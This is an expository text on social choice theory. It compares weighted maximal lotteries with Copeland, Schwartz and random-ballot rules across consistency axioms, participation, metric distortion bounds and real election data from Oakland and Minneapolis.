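An election's outcome can change because a party nominates several similar candidates, two districts pool their ballots, or somebody stays at home. Weighted maximal lotteries handle these changes better than the rules that use only the majority graph, though they have one clear failure when a new candidate enters.

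### Clones

Candidates are clones if no voter ranks another candidate between them. Cloning-consistency requires that splitting one candidate into clones not change any other candidate's probability of winning. Without this property, a party could help itself or hurt a rival by nominating clones.

With the ballots a b c, b c a and c a b, every rule in this comparison gives each candidate probability 1/3. Replacing b with three clones can give the ballots a b1 b2 b3 c, b2 b3 b1 c a, and c a b3 b1 b2. Candidate a beats all three clones, each clone beats c, and c beats a. The clones also form a cycle among themselves.

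| Rule | a | The three clones together | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-score Copeland | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional Copeland | 3/10 | 6/10 | 1/10 |
| Schwartz | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Maximal lottery, unweighted and weighted | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under the top-score Copeland rule, each clone of b gives a another win, so a's supporters would want as many clones of b as possible. Under the Schwartz rule, b's own party benefits. Every clone has a chain of majority wins to each other candidate through c and a, so k clones together get k/(k + 2), even if all the voters agree that most of the clones are worse than b. The iterative Condorcet rule and the voting caterpillar are not clone-proof either. In the four-candidate cycle, adding d just below b on every ballot raised a's chance from 1/3 to 5/12 under both rules.

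Both maximal lotteries leave the probabilities of a and c unchanged and give each clone 1/9. They satisfy a stronger axiom, composition-consistency, which also determines how the clones share b's old probability. Each clone must get that probability multiplied by its chance of winning an election among only the clones.

Maximal lotteries have this property because a maximal lottery for the election with b alone stays maximal when b's probability is divided among the clones according to a maximal lottery q over them. The expected margin against an outsider does not change, because every clone has b's margin over that outsider. The expected margin against a clone is the old lottery's margin against b, plus b's old probability times q's margin against that clone. Neither term can be negative, so the new lottery is maximal. The same argument works when only the signs of the margins are used.

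The random ballot meets only the weaker axiom. Suppose two voters rank a b′ b, one ranks a b b′ and three rank b b′ a. The random ballot gives a and b 1/2 each. If only the clones b and b′ stood, b would get 2/3 and b′ 1/3, so composition-consistency requires their combined 1/2 to be split into 1/3 for b and 1/6 for b′.

### Merged electorates

Population-consistency requires that if a rule accepts the same lottery in two districts voting on the same candidates, it also accepts that lottery when the districts pool their ballots. The axiom treats a rule as returning every acceptable lottery, since an electorate with an even number of voters can have several maximal lotteries.

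Weighted maximal lotteries pass the merged-electorate test because each pooled margin is the sum of the two districts' margins. So a lottery with no negative expected margin against any candidate in either district has none in the pooled electorate.

Rules that use only the majority graph can give two districts the same lottery but give their merged electorate a different one. In one district, two voters rank a b c, two rank b c a and one ranks c a b. In the other, two rank b a c, one ranks a c b and two rank c b a. The majorities form a cycle in each district, in opposite directions, so every neutral rule that uses only the majority graph gives each candidate 1/3 in both. In the pooled electorate, b beats a and c by six votes to four. The top-score Copeland rule, the Schwartz rule and the unweighted maximal lottery all elect b with certainty, and the proportional Copeland rule gives b 2/3.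 The weighted maximal lottery avoids this inconsistency because its results differ between the districts, with 3/5 for a in the first and 3/5 for c in the second.

Population-consistency belongs to the tradition of Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary and rival. Rules that award points for places on a ballot have this property, and J. H. Smith and H. P. Young made it their defining feature in the 1970s. Young and A. B. Levenglick proved in 1978 that no Condorcet-consistent rule that returns a set of winners has it. According to Brandl and Brandt, this conflict can arise with three candidates and electorates of at most nine voters, but eight voters are too few.

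### Why no set of winners meets both axioms

Population-consistency and composition-consistency also conflict with each other if a rule must return a set of tied winners. Brandl and colleagues prove this with six small electorates in their paper on consistent probabilistic social choice.

| Ballots | Why a and b must both be in the winning set |
|---|---|
| a b c, b c a, c a b | By symmetry, all three candidates tie |
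| a b c, c b a | The ballots are opposites, and all three tie |
| b c a, a c b | The same |
| c a b, b a c | The same |
| a b c, b c a | b and c are clones, everyone prefers b to c, and a ties with b |
| a c b, b a c | a and c are clones, everyone prefers a to c, and a ties with b |

The second row uses composition-consistency as well as symmetry. In that row, candidates a and b are clones that tie with each other, and as a pair they tie with c.

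Pooling all six electorates gives 13 voters. By population-consistency a and b must still tie, although a beats b by seven votes to six. They also tie if any one ballot is added to a thousand copies of these 13 voters, because the new electorate still divides into whole copies of the six small ones, in slightly different numbers. For example, adding a ballot c b a gives 999 copies of the first electorate, 1,001 of the second, third and fourth, 1,000 of the fifth and 999 of the sixth.

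A rule that returns every undominated candidate meets both consistency axioms, but it often returns nearly the whole field. The theorem therefore assumes modest decisiveness, meaning that adding one suitable voter can always break a tie. Brandl and Brandt's 2026 update proves the impossibility with cloning-consistency in place of composition-consistency.

### The one rule that meets both with lotteries

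Once a rule may return lotteries, the conflict disappears, and Brandl and colleagues prove that weighted maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets both axioms. The 2026 version covers ordinary finite electorates and asks four further things of a rule:

- Copying the whole electorate changes nothing.
- A lone voter choosing between two candidates never gets the worse one with certainty.
- If a lottery is the only acceptable one whenever a fixed group joins any number of copies of an electorate, that lottery is acceptable without the group.
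- When several lotteries are acceptable, some single extra voter leaves only one.

A rule must also accept every mixture of two acceptable lotteries. The proof then runs in four stages.

1. The rule must be neutral. Adding x as a clone of a and then removing a amounts to renaming a, and neither step changes the total probability.
2. With two candidates, the rule must follow the majority. Composition-consistency implies that a rule that gives both candidates a chance must accept every lottery between them. If it did so when 60% of voters prefer a, neutrality would give the same result at 40%, and population-consistency at every share in between, so one voter could not break the tie. Ties therefore occur only at exactly 50%. If b won at 60%, then a would win at 40%. Since a also wins at 100%, population-consistency would make a acceptable at 60% too, which is a contradiction.
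3. With more candidates, suppose the rule accepts a lottery that is not maximal. Brandl and colleagues use clones and pooled electorates to build a whole region of elections in which the rule accepts a uniform draw among the same two or more candidates. The region surrounds the election in which every ranking is equally common. Close to that election the rule must also accept any Condorcet winner, so some elections there have ties that no single voter can break.
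4. Every maximal lottery must be acceptable. Each corner of the set of maximal lotteries is the limit of lotteries that are the only maximal ones in nearby elections. The third condition above then carries it over to the original election, and mixing the corners gives the rest.

If one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped, another rule usually satisfies the rest. The random ballot meets every condition except composition-consistency. Cubing the margins before solving the game gives a rule that meets every condition except population-consistency. A rule that accepts all lotteries fails only the tie-breaking condition, and a maximal lottery computed from reversed ballots fails only the condition on a lone voter. The theorem also needs an unlimited supply of possible candidates. With a fixed supply of five or more, Brandl and Brandt find a rule that sometimes accepts extra lotteries with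 irrational probabilities, though the result still holds approximately.

A variant replaces composition-consistency with cloning-consistency and adds Condorcet consistency, because the random ballot is not Condorcet consistent and is therefore ruled out. The 2026 version requires only that a candidate who beats or ties with everyone be an acceptable winner, and that a technical condition on rational probabilities hold. This variant may persuade more people, since its axioms do not specify how the clones' share is divided among them.

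### Dominated candidates

The proportional Copeland rule, the Schwartz rule, the iterative Condorcet rule and the caterpillar can elect a dominated candidate, such as d in the four-candidate cycle. The top-score Copeland rule and both maximal lotteries never elect one.

A lottery can be inefficient even if it draws only undominated candidates. It is efficient by stochastic dominance if no other lottery is at least as good for every voter, whatever utilities fit their rankings, and better for some voter. Weighted maximal lotteries pass this test and a stricter one based on the comparison of draws. Brandt and colleagues point out that the proof is immediate. If some lottery q won this comparison against a weighted maximal lottery p for one voter and lost it for none, summing over voters would give q a positive expected margin over p, so p would not be maximal.

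Brandl and colleagues, in their comparison of maximal lottery schemes, prove that no other member of Fishburn's family is always efficient by stochastic dominance. They also prove a broader result about the majority graph, using five voters and nine candidates:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a d i b e g c f h |
| 2 | b f i c d g a e h |
| 3 | e h c d g b f i a |
| 4 | e g c f h a d i b |
| 5 | f h a d i b e g c |

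If the candidates are placed around a circle in the order of voter 1's ballot, each one beats the next four clockwise and loses to the other four. For example, a beats d, i, b and e. Turning the circle by one place leaves the majority graph unchanged, so a neutral rule that uses only this graph must give every candidate probability 1/9.

Under any utilities that fit their rankings, all five voters would prefer a lottery that gives a, b and c 1/9 each and d, e and f 2/9 each. This lottery moves the probability of g, h and i to d, e and f, which helps every voter because each of g, h and i stands directly below a different one of d, e and f on every ballot. For example, voter 1 has d above i, e above g and f above h, while voter 2 has f above i, d above g and e above h.

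Therefore, no neutral rule that uses only the arrows can be efficient in this sense with nine or more candidates and five, seven, or at least nine voters. This includes the top-score Copeland rule and the unweighted maximal lottery, although neither ever elects a dominated candidate. The weighted lottery uses the margins, which are not symmetric here. For example, candidate d beats g and i by four votes to one but loses to h by only three to two. The weighted lottery gives d, e and f 1/3 each.

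The result depends on neutrality, because a rule that always elects the alphabetically first undominated candidate would be efficient. It also applies only to elections, since a round robin has no voters who could all prefer another lottery.

### Absent voters

Participation requires that no voter do better by staying at home. Fishburn and Steven Brams showed in 1983 that the single transferable vote violates this requirement, and called the failure the no-show paradox. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule that names a single winner has the same flaw when there are at least four candidates and 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the number of voters to 12 using a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. The solver also found a Condorcet-consistent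 rule that satisfies participation for four candidates and up to 11 voters, so the bound of 12 is exact.

Participation implies that a winner still wins after a voter who ranks it first joins or a voter who ranks it last leaves. The proof uses both facts. It starts with ten voters, of whom three rank b d c a, three c a b d, two a b d c and two d c a b. Swapping a with d and b with c leaves this electorate unchanged, so it is enough to show that neither a nor b can win.

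1. Two voters with the ranking a b c d join. Neither may end up worse off, so the winner is still a or b.
2. If the winner is a, let two b d c a voters leave and one a c d b voter join. Candidate a must still win, but c now beats every rival by six votes to five.
3. If the winner is b, let one d c a b voter leave, which keeps b in place, and then two c a b d voters. Neither may gain by leaving, so the winner is b or d.
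4. If it is b, let two b a d c voters join. Candidate b must still win, but a now beats every rival.
5. If it is d, let one a b c d voter leave and three d c b a voters join. Candidate d must still win, but b now beats every rival.

Lotteries make the paradox less severe, though not for every rule. Suppose two voters rank b c d a, one ranks c d a b and one ranks a b c d. Candidates a and b tie, b beats c and d, c beats d, and both c and d beat a. A fifth voter, who ranks a b c d, breaks the tie in favour of a. Without this voter, there is more than one maximal lottery, and the table assumes that the rule gives a and b equal chances.

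| Rule | Without the fifth voter | With the fifth voter |
|---|---|---|
| Top-score Copeland | b 1 | b 1/2, c 1/2 |
| Schwartz | b 1 | 1/4 each |
| Unweighted maximal lottery | a 1/2, b 1/2 | a 1/3, b 1/3, c 1/3 |
| Weighted maximal lottery | a 1/2, b 1/2 | a 3/5, b 1/5, c 1/5 |
| Proportional Copeland | a 1/12, b 5/12, c 1/3, d 1/6 | a 1/6, b 1/3, c 1/3, d 1/6 |

Under the top-score Copeland rule and the unweighted maximal lottery, voting makes the fifth voter worse off for any utilities that fit the ranking. Under the Schwartz rule, the new draw is worse than b with probability 1/2 and better with probability 1/4. The proportional Copeland rule never makes a voter worse off for voting, because an extra ballot can only move each contest's share of probability towards the candidate the voter prefers.

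Under the weighted maximal lottery, the fifth voter is exactly as likely to prefer the new draw as the old one. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* that a voter is always at least as likely to prefer the draw with their ballot as the draw without it. Let p be the lottery with the voter and p′ the lottery without. When the voter's ballot is counted, p has a non-negative expected margin over p′. When it is not, p′ has a non-negative expected margin over p. Adding the two margins cancels everyone else's ballots and leaves only the voter's own comparison of p with p′, which therefore cannot be negative. The same sum works for a group, so its members can never all gain by abstaining. The argument depends on adding margins, so it does not work for the unweighted version. The paper also cites a proof that no rule based on the majority graph alone can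 both exclude dominated candidates and guarantee that no voter gains by abstaining, whatever the voters' utilities.

They also prove a converse. Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule gives the same result when the whole electorate is copied, but picks a lottery p over which some candidate x has a positive expected margin. After the electorate is copied many times, each existing voter is matched by a newcomer with the opposite ranking, and a few more newcomers make x the Condorcet winner. The rule must now elect x, but the newcomers as a group prefer p, the result without them, by an amount that grows with the number of copies. A Condorcet-consistent rule that protects groups in this sense must therefore return maximal lotteries.

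Comparing draws ignores how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, so a voter can still lose expected utility by voting. With six voters forming two copies of the Condorcet paradox, the weighted lottery gives each candidate 1/3. A seventh voter, with the ranking a b c, changes the lottery to 3/7 for a, 1/7 for b and 3/7 for c. If that voter's utilities are 10 for a, 7 for b and 0 for c, their expected utility falls from about 5.7 to 5.3. Any voter with this ranking who values b at more than halfway between c and a also loses by voting.

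Brandt and colleagues show that with four or more candidates and 12 or more voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule, randomised or not, sometimes gives a voter a lottery that does not stochastically dominate the result of abstaining.

### Added candidates

A rule is regular if adding a candidate never raises an existing candidate's probability of winning. Maximal lotteries are not regular. In the earlier example from *Distortion in Online Voting*, adding a candidate raised a losing candidate's probability from 0 to 1/3.

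This failure follows from Condorcet consistency itself. In a three-cycle, some candidate x has a positive chance. If the candidate that x beats is removed, x faces only the candidate that beats it, so x's chance must be 0. Putting the removed candidate back raises x's chance. The proportional Copeland rule also fails, because a candidate with no wins gains a chance when a newcomer it can beat enters. The random ballot is regular, since a newcomer can only take first places from the others.

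Maximal lotteries do meet a different requirement, agenda-consistency, which Brandl and colleagues discuss in their paper on consistent probabilistic social choice. A lottery that draws only from the overlap of two fields of candidates is maximal in both fields exactly when it is maximal in the combined field. This holds because a lottery is maximal if it passes a separate test against each candidate. Removing candidates that a maximal lottery never draws therefore leaves it maximal. The top-score Copeland rule lacks this property. In the four-candidate cycle, candidate d had no chance of winning, but its presence took away c's 1/3 chance.

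*Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (Sprumont, 2025) studies rules that use only the share of voters who prefer each candidate to each other one. With two candidates on the menu, each wins with a probability equal to its vote share, so a 51% majority gives a 51% chance of winning. For larger menus, the choices must be rationalisable, meaning that a single probability distribution over rankings explains the choices from every menu. One draws a ranking from this distribution and elects its highest candidate on the menu. Any such rule is regular, meaning that adding a candidate never raises another's chance of winning, because in each ranking the newcomer either wins or leaves the winner unchanged.

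In the Condorcet paradox, every majority is two thirds, and the only distribution that fits these vote shares gives 1/3 to each of the three original ballots. Under this distribution, candidate b, which loses to a, has a 1/3 chance of winning both against a alone and when c joins. The maximal lottery gives b no chance against a alone and a 1/3 chance when c joins.

More than one distribution of rankings can usually produce the same vote shares. If every contest among three candidates is a 50–50 tie, the voters could be split between a b c and c b a, which would give a and c probability 1/2 each, or between a c b and b c a, which would give a and b probability 1/2 each. Sprumont proves that a neutral rule exists by listing every smallest set of rankings that could produce the shares, working out the weights for each set and averaging the resulting lotteries. However, regularity forces the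 choice within some menus to depend on comparisons with candidates outside them, and the method does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner is chosen.

The table shows how the three families perform on the axioms, with the random ballot for comparison. The two participation rows differ in how voters compare lotteries.

| Axiom | Top-score Copeland | Proportional Copeland | Schwartz | Unweighted maximal lottery | Weighted maximal lottery | Random ballot |
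|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Strategyproofness | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Cloning-consistency | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Composition-consistency | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Population-consistency | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Never elects a dominated candidate | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
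| Efficiency by stochastic dominance | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Participation, by stochastic dominance | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Participation, by comparison of draws | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Regularity | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

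## How far can the chosen winner be from the best choice on average?

Suppose a town votes on where to build a swimming pool, and every resident wants it as close to home as possible. The best site has the smallest average distance to the residents. The ballots show only how each resident ranks the sites, so a voting rule may pick a site that is farther away on average. Metric distortion measures how much farther away that site is in the worst case.

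Voters and candidates are points in a space, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. In politics, distance can stand for disagreement. The best candidate is the one with the smallest average distance to the voters. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's expected average distance to the best candidate's average distance, over all elections and all distances that fit the ballots. Using total distances would give the same ratio.

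### Why majorities alone cannot guarantee better than 3

Suppose there are only two candidates, a and b, and a rule sees only that a majority prefers a.

If every voter stands on a, the average distance to a is 0, so giving b any chance would make the ratio infinite and the rule must elect a with certainty. A tournament rule uses only the majority result, so it must also elect a when 51% of the voters stand halfway between the two candidates and vote for a, while the other 49% stand on b. With a and b one kilometre apart, the average distance is then 0.51 · ½ + 0.49 = 0.745 km to a and 0.255 km to b, a ratio of about 2.9. As the majority narrows, the ratio approaches 3.

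The second case applies to every Condorcet-consistent rule, even one that uses the margins, since a is the Condorcet winner. It also limits deterministic rules, because in an exact tie whichever candidate the rule picks may cost three times as much as the other. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, found a deterministic rule whose winner never costs more than three times the minimum. In the tied election, a coin toss has an expected cost of only twice the smaller one.

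### How a Condorcet winner and a maximal lottery achieve 3

Suppose candidate a beats the best candidate, o. A voter who prefers a is at least as close to a as to o, so the distance between a and o is at most twice that voter's distance to o. Because a beats o, each voter who prefers o can be paired with a different voter who prefers a. Electing a instead of o increases the first voter's distance to the winner by at most the distance between a and o, which is at most twice the second voter's distance to o. Adding up the pairs shows that a's total distance to the voters exceeds o's by at most twice o's total, so it is at most three times o's total.

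A maximal lottery may draw candidates that lose to o, so this pairing can fail for individual draws. The proof in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* instead compares the costs one distance at a time. For a given distance t, a candidate is near if it is within t of o and far otherwise.

- If a voter is more than t farther from candidate j than from o, that voter ranks every near candidate above j. A near candidate ranked below j would be at least as far away as j, but it can be at most t farther away than o.
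- If a voter ranks some far candidate above o, that voter is more than t/2 from o.

For each distance t, let L be the probability that the lottery draws a far candidate and a random voter ranks every near candidate above it. Let R be the share of voters who rank some far candidate above o. Summed over all t, L is at least the lottery's extra cost compared with o, and R is at most twice o's cost. So if L never exceeds R, the lottery's cost is at most three times o's, which means the distortion is at most 3.

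Let P be the probability that a maximal lottery draws a far candidate. Then L ≤ P/2 ≤ R, for these reasons:

1. A voter who ranks every near candidate above the far draw also prefers a near draw to it. A random voter prefers a near draw to a far draw with probability at most ½, because otherwise the near part of the lottery would beat the whole lottery. So L is at most P/2.
2. Let u be the probability that a random voter prefers a far draw to o. This is at most R. A voter who prefers a near draw to o must either prefer the near draw to the far draw or prefer the far draw to o, which has probability at most ½ + u.
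3. A random voter prefers the whole lottery's draw to o with probability at least ½, counting a draw of o itself as half. So ½ ≤ P · u + (1 − P)(½ + u), which simplifies to P/2 ≤ u.

If the lottery draws only near candidates, L is 0. If it draws only far ones, comparing it with o gives both inequalities directly.

### What the other rules guarantee

*The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2024) gives an exact formula for rules that use only the majority graph. It is based on the number of steps needed to get from the winner to another candidate, where each step goes to someone the current candidate beats or ties with. If s is the average number of steps, over the random choice of winner, to the candidate who is hardest to reach, the worst ratio for that graph is 1 + 2s. A Condorcet winner reaches everyone else in one step, so electing one gives a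 worst ratio of 3.

The unweighted maximal lottery guarantees a distortion of at most 4. It draws only candidates that can reach every rival in at most two steps. For any given rival, the probability of drawing a candidate that needs the second step is at most half, so s is at most 1.5. Frank and Lederer prove that no rule based on the majority graph alone can guarantee a distortion below 4 − 3/m when the number of candidates m is odd.

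The top-score Copeland rule guarantees that the winner's average distance from voters is at most 5 times that of the best candidate, because a top scorer beats every other candidate directly or beats someone who does. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) credits this bound to a 2015 paper by Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, who introduced metric distortion. An election with five candidates can come close to the bound. Suppose a beats b, c and d, which form a cycle and all beat e, while e beats a. Candidate a is then the only top scorer, with three wins. Candidates b, c and d stand at the same spot, 2 km from e. Almost half the voters stand at e, and almost half stand midway between e and that spot. Candidate a is 2 km from e and 3 km from the second group. A few voters, equally far from all the candidates, decide the close contests. The average distance is then about 0.5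 km for e and 2.5 km for a.

The proportional Copeland rule has no finite bound when there are three or more candidates. If every voter is at the same position as one of the m candidates, the voters' distance to that candidate is 0, but the candidate still loses with probability 1 − 2/m.

For the Schwartz rule, Frank and Lederer's formula gives a distortion of m. In the four-candidate cycle, d beats c, c beats a and a beats b, and d has no shorter route to b. Candidates d, c, a and b are therefore 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps from b, an average of 1.5, so the ratio can approach 4. In a larger tournament of this kind, each candidate beats the next one in a line but loses to all the later ones, so the average distance to the last candidate is (m − 1)/2 steps.

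| Rule | Worst ratio in the four-candidate cycle | Worst ratio with any number m of candidates, m ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted maximal lottery | at most 3 | 3 |
| Unweighted maximal lottery | 3.67 | at most 4 |
| Top-score Copeland | 4 | at most 5 |
| Schwartz | 4 | m |
| Proportional Copeland | 3.33 | no limit |

The proportional rule has the lowest ratio in the cycle among the rules that use only the majority graph, because it spreads its probability over candidates in different places. This spreading gives it a very high ratio when the voters agree.

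### Mixing two rules to beat 3

The random ballot also achieves a bound of 3. If it draws voter i, the distance from i's favourite to o is at most twice the distance from i to o, so every other voter is at most that much farther from the winner than from o. Averaging over all voters and draws gives 3 − 2/n for n voters, as Anshelevich and Postl (2015) showed in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*.

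Earlier work had proved that no rule can guarantee less than 3 if it uses only pairwise comparisons, as the maximal lottery does, or elects only voters' first choices, as the random ballot does. Neither limit applies to a mixture of the two kinds of rule.

Since P is at most 1, a maximal lottery satisfies L ≤ ½ as well as L ≤ R. L is therefore below R whenever R is above ½, so the second rule needs to do well when R is small. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* uses a maximal lottery about 55% of the time. Otherwise it removes the candidates that others clearly cover and elects a random voter's favourite among the rest. This mixture has a distortion of at most 2.753.

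Frank's *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* and Ye's *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, both from August 2026, independently reached a distortion of 5/2 by combining maximal lotteries with a simpler rule, which Ye calls the veto lottery. Each candidate starts with a score equal to its share of first-place votes. Every voter then steadily lowers the score of their least favourite candidate among those with a positive score, until all scores are zero. A candidate's probability is proportional to its average score over the process.

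In the five-voter election with two ballots a b c, two b c a and one c a b, the veto lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The weighted maximal lottery gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so an equal mixture of the two lotteries gives 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15.

The proof needs one new inequality. Voters who rank every near candidate above some far candidate that still has a positive score must be vetoing far candidates. The far candidates' total score therefore falls at least as fast as the share of such voters, and summing over the whole process shows that L is at most the square of that total's starting value. The starting value is at most R, because anyone whose first choice is far ranks it above o. So the veto lottery has L ≤ R², and the equal mixture has

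L ≤ (R² + min(R, ½)) / 2 ≤ ¾R.

The extra cost is at most ¾ of twice o's cost, which gives 5/2.

Frank's example shows that this bound is exact. Each voter ranks one of many fringe candidates first, followed by a and b, and a slim majority puts b above a. Each voter is at distance 1 from a and from everyone they rank above a, and at distance 3 from everyone else. The average distance from the voters is then 1 for a, about 2 for b and about 3 for the fringe candidates. The maximal lottery elects b, the Condorcet winner, and the veto lottery draws only fringe candidates, so the mixture's average distance is about 2.5. Ye proves that changing the weights, even ballot by ballot, cannot improve on 5/2.

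Here a Condorcet winner gets only half the probability. Any rule with a distortion below 3 must sometimes elect a Condorcet winner with probability less than 1, because a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has a distortion of at least 3, even with only two candidates and a bare majority between them.

### Stable lotteries

The best bound so far comes from changing the game instead of mixing rules. In the new game, Red draws k candidates from a lottery, Blue names one, and a random voter picks a favourite among all k + 1. Red's best lottery is called a stable k-lottery, and the rule elects one candidate drawn from it. When k is 1, this is a maximal lottery.

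With two candidates and k = 2, a candidate with a share s of the votes wins with probability 3s − 1 when s is between one third and two thirds. A 51% majority therefore wins with probability 53%, a 60% majority with probability 80%, and a two-thirds majority with certainty. The rule's worst ratio with two candidates is about 2.07.

Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that stable 2-lotteries have a distortion of 7/3 for any number of candidates. Their proof bounds each voter's loss separately, with a correction term. If k + 1 candidates are drawn from the lottery and a random voter picks their favourite, that favourite has the same distribution as a single draw, so the corrections cancel on average.

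Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, makes the number of draws random, with possible values of 1, 2, 9 and 10. Cai and colleagues improve the bound to 2.1248 by making Blue's winning probability depend on how highly the voter ranks Blue's candidate relative to the lottery. No randomised rule can achieve less than 2.1126, so any further improvement must be small. Shah obtained the proofs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to that model and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

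### Short lists and late candidates

A lottery with many unequal probabilities is hard to explain or audit. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a uniform draw from a published list can bring distortion below 3 by a fixed amount, and that the list need not grow with the size of the election. *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (Jia and Peng, 2026) cuts the list to 164 names, with repeats allowed.

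Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, show that a lottery over two candidates can always achieve a distortion below 3 if their probabilities may differ. The proven improvement is so small that one would have to take logarithms of its reciprocal more than 4,000 times in a row to bring it down to 1. But if half the voters rank the same candidate first, some lottery over two candidates has a distortion of at most 7/3. Nobody knows whether a fair coin toss between two candidates can always achieve a distortion below 3.

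No lottery over two candidates can guarantee an expected average distance from the voters of less than 7/3 times that of the best candidate. In some elections, whichever two candidates are in the lottery, nearly two thirds of the voters prefer some third candidate c to both. Suppose every voter is at distance 1 from c and from everyone they rank above c, and at distance 3 from the rest. Then the average distance to c is 1, while the lottery's expected average distance is at least about ⅔ · 3 + ⅓ · 1 = 7/3.

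*Distortion in Online Voting* studies a committee whose candidates arrive one at a time. All the voters are there from the start, and after each arrival the committee must keep its current choice or replace it for good. No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below √13, about 3.61, even with three candidates, and the best known rule for any number of candidates guarantees about 4.24. The random ballot still guarantees 3 − 2/n, because the committee can draw one voter at the start and switch whenever that voter prefers the newcomer. The same conversion works for any regular rule whose result does not depend on the order of arrival, which excludes maximal lotteries.

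### What a worst-case ratio leaves out

The elections that give a rule its worst ratio may be unusual. Frank and Lederer generated elections from 14 models, with 5, 10 or 15 candidates and 11 to 201 voters, and computed the worst ratio for each set of ballots. The averages mostly fell between 2 and 2.5. The two maximal lotteries performed almost identically, although their guarantees are 3 and 4. In models where voters' preferences had some structure, they did only slightly worse than the mixture with a guarantee of 2.753. These results weaken the case for choosing a rule by its guarantee alone, although they still assume the least favourable distances for each set of ballots.

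A rule can do well on average and still sometimes elect a very bad candidate. Suppose all but one of n voters share one candidate's position and the last voter shares a rival's. The random ballot may elect the rival, whose total distance from the voters is n − 1 times the minimum, yet the expected total distance is less than twice the minimum. Maximal lotteries limit this danger. In their work on short lists, Cai and colleagues prove that every candidate a weighted maximal lottery can draw has a total distance less than 8.13 times the minimum.

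Adding up distances lets one voter's extra kilometre cancel out a kilometre saved by another. Anshelevich and Postl also study the median voter's distance, for which the top-score Copeland rule's bound is still 5. No deterministic rule can guarantee less than 5, but a randomised rule can guarantee 4. Some decisions need a measure other than these two. For example, a committee that cares about minority rights may not accept a small average loss if a few people bear all of it.

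## How often would a draw be needed, and where are the rules used?

With three or more competitors, the proportional Copeland rule always needs a draw, because it gives even a Condorcet winner a chance of only 2/m. The other rules need no draw when there is a Condorcet winner. When there is none, and no two competitors tie, the Schwartz rule and both maximal lotteries always need one. The top-score Copeland rule can sometimes avoid a draw if there are at least five competitors, because one that has lost a match may still have more wins than anyone else. How often a draw is needed therefore depends mostly on how often a Condorcet winner exists.

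### Condorcet winners in real elections

William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that the Condorcet paradox can occur but "probably is not a widespread phenomenon", as Brandl and colleagues report in their paper on consistent probabilistic social choice. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots.

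| Collection | Elections | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices, 1998–2024 | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils, 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian states and mayors, 2015–2023 | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls on a free voting site | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows had no Condorcet winner, or about one in 120. The online polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots, compared with more than 5,000 in the Scottish elections. Two options often tie in online polls this small, and a single tie can rule out a Condorcet winner, so the share of polls with a true cycle is probably well below 26%.

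How often a draw is needed also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers political ballots, sports results and other kinds of rankings. In a Formula 1 season, for example, each race can be treated as a ballot ranking the drivers. Overall, 86% of these elections have a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of the city rankings do. Another 8% of the elections, and 28% of the city rankings, have a candidate that ties with at least one other but loses to none. A maximal lottery can elect such a candidate without a draw.

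In the United States, the two elections without a Condorcet winner were a city council race in Minneapolis in 2021 and a school board race in Oakland, California, in 2022. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes the Oakland race as the first documented case in which voters could rank all the candidates. Each race had a top cycle of three candidates. The margins that Todd and Volić report give the following weighted maximal lotteries:

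| Election | Majorities in the cycle | Weighted maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 | Hutchinson 0.62, Manigo 0.33, Resnick 0.05 |
| Minneapolis | Arab beat Gordon by 225, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, Worlobah beat Arab by 15 | Worlobah 0.72, Arab 0.23, Gordon 0.05 |

The Schwartz rule, the top-score Copeland rule and the unweighted maximal lottery would give each of the three candidates in the cycle a 1/3 chance of winning in both races. In Minneapolis, two other candidates lost to all three, and one of them, Anderson, beat the other. The proportional Copeland rule would give Anderson a 1/10 chance.

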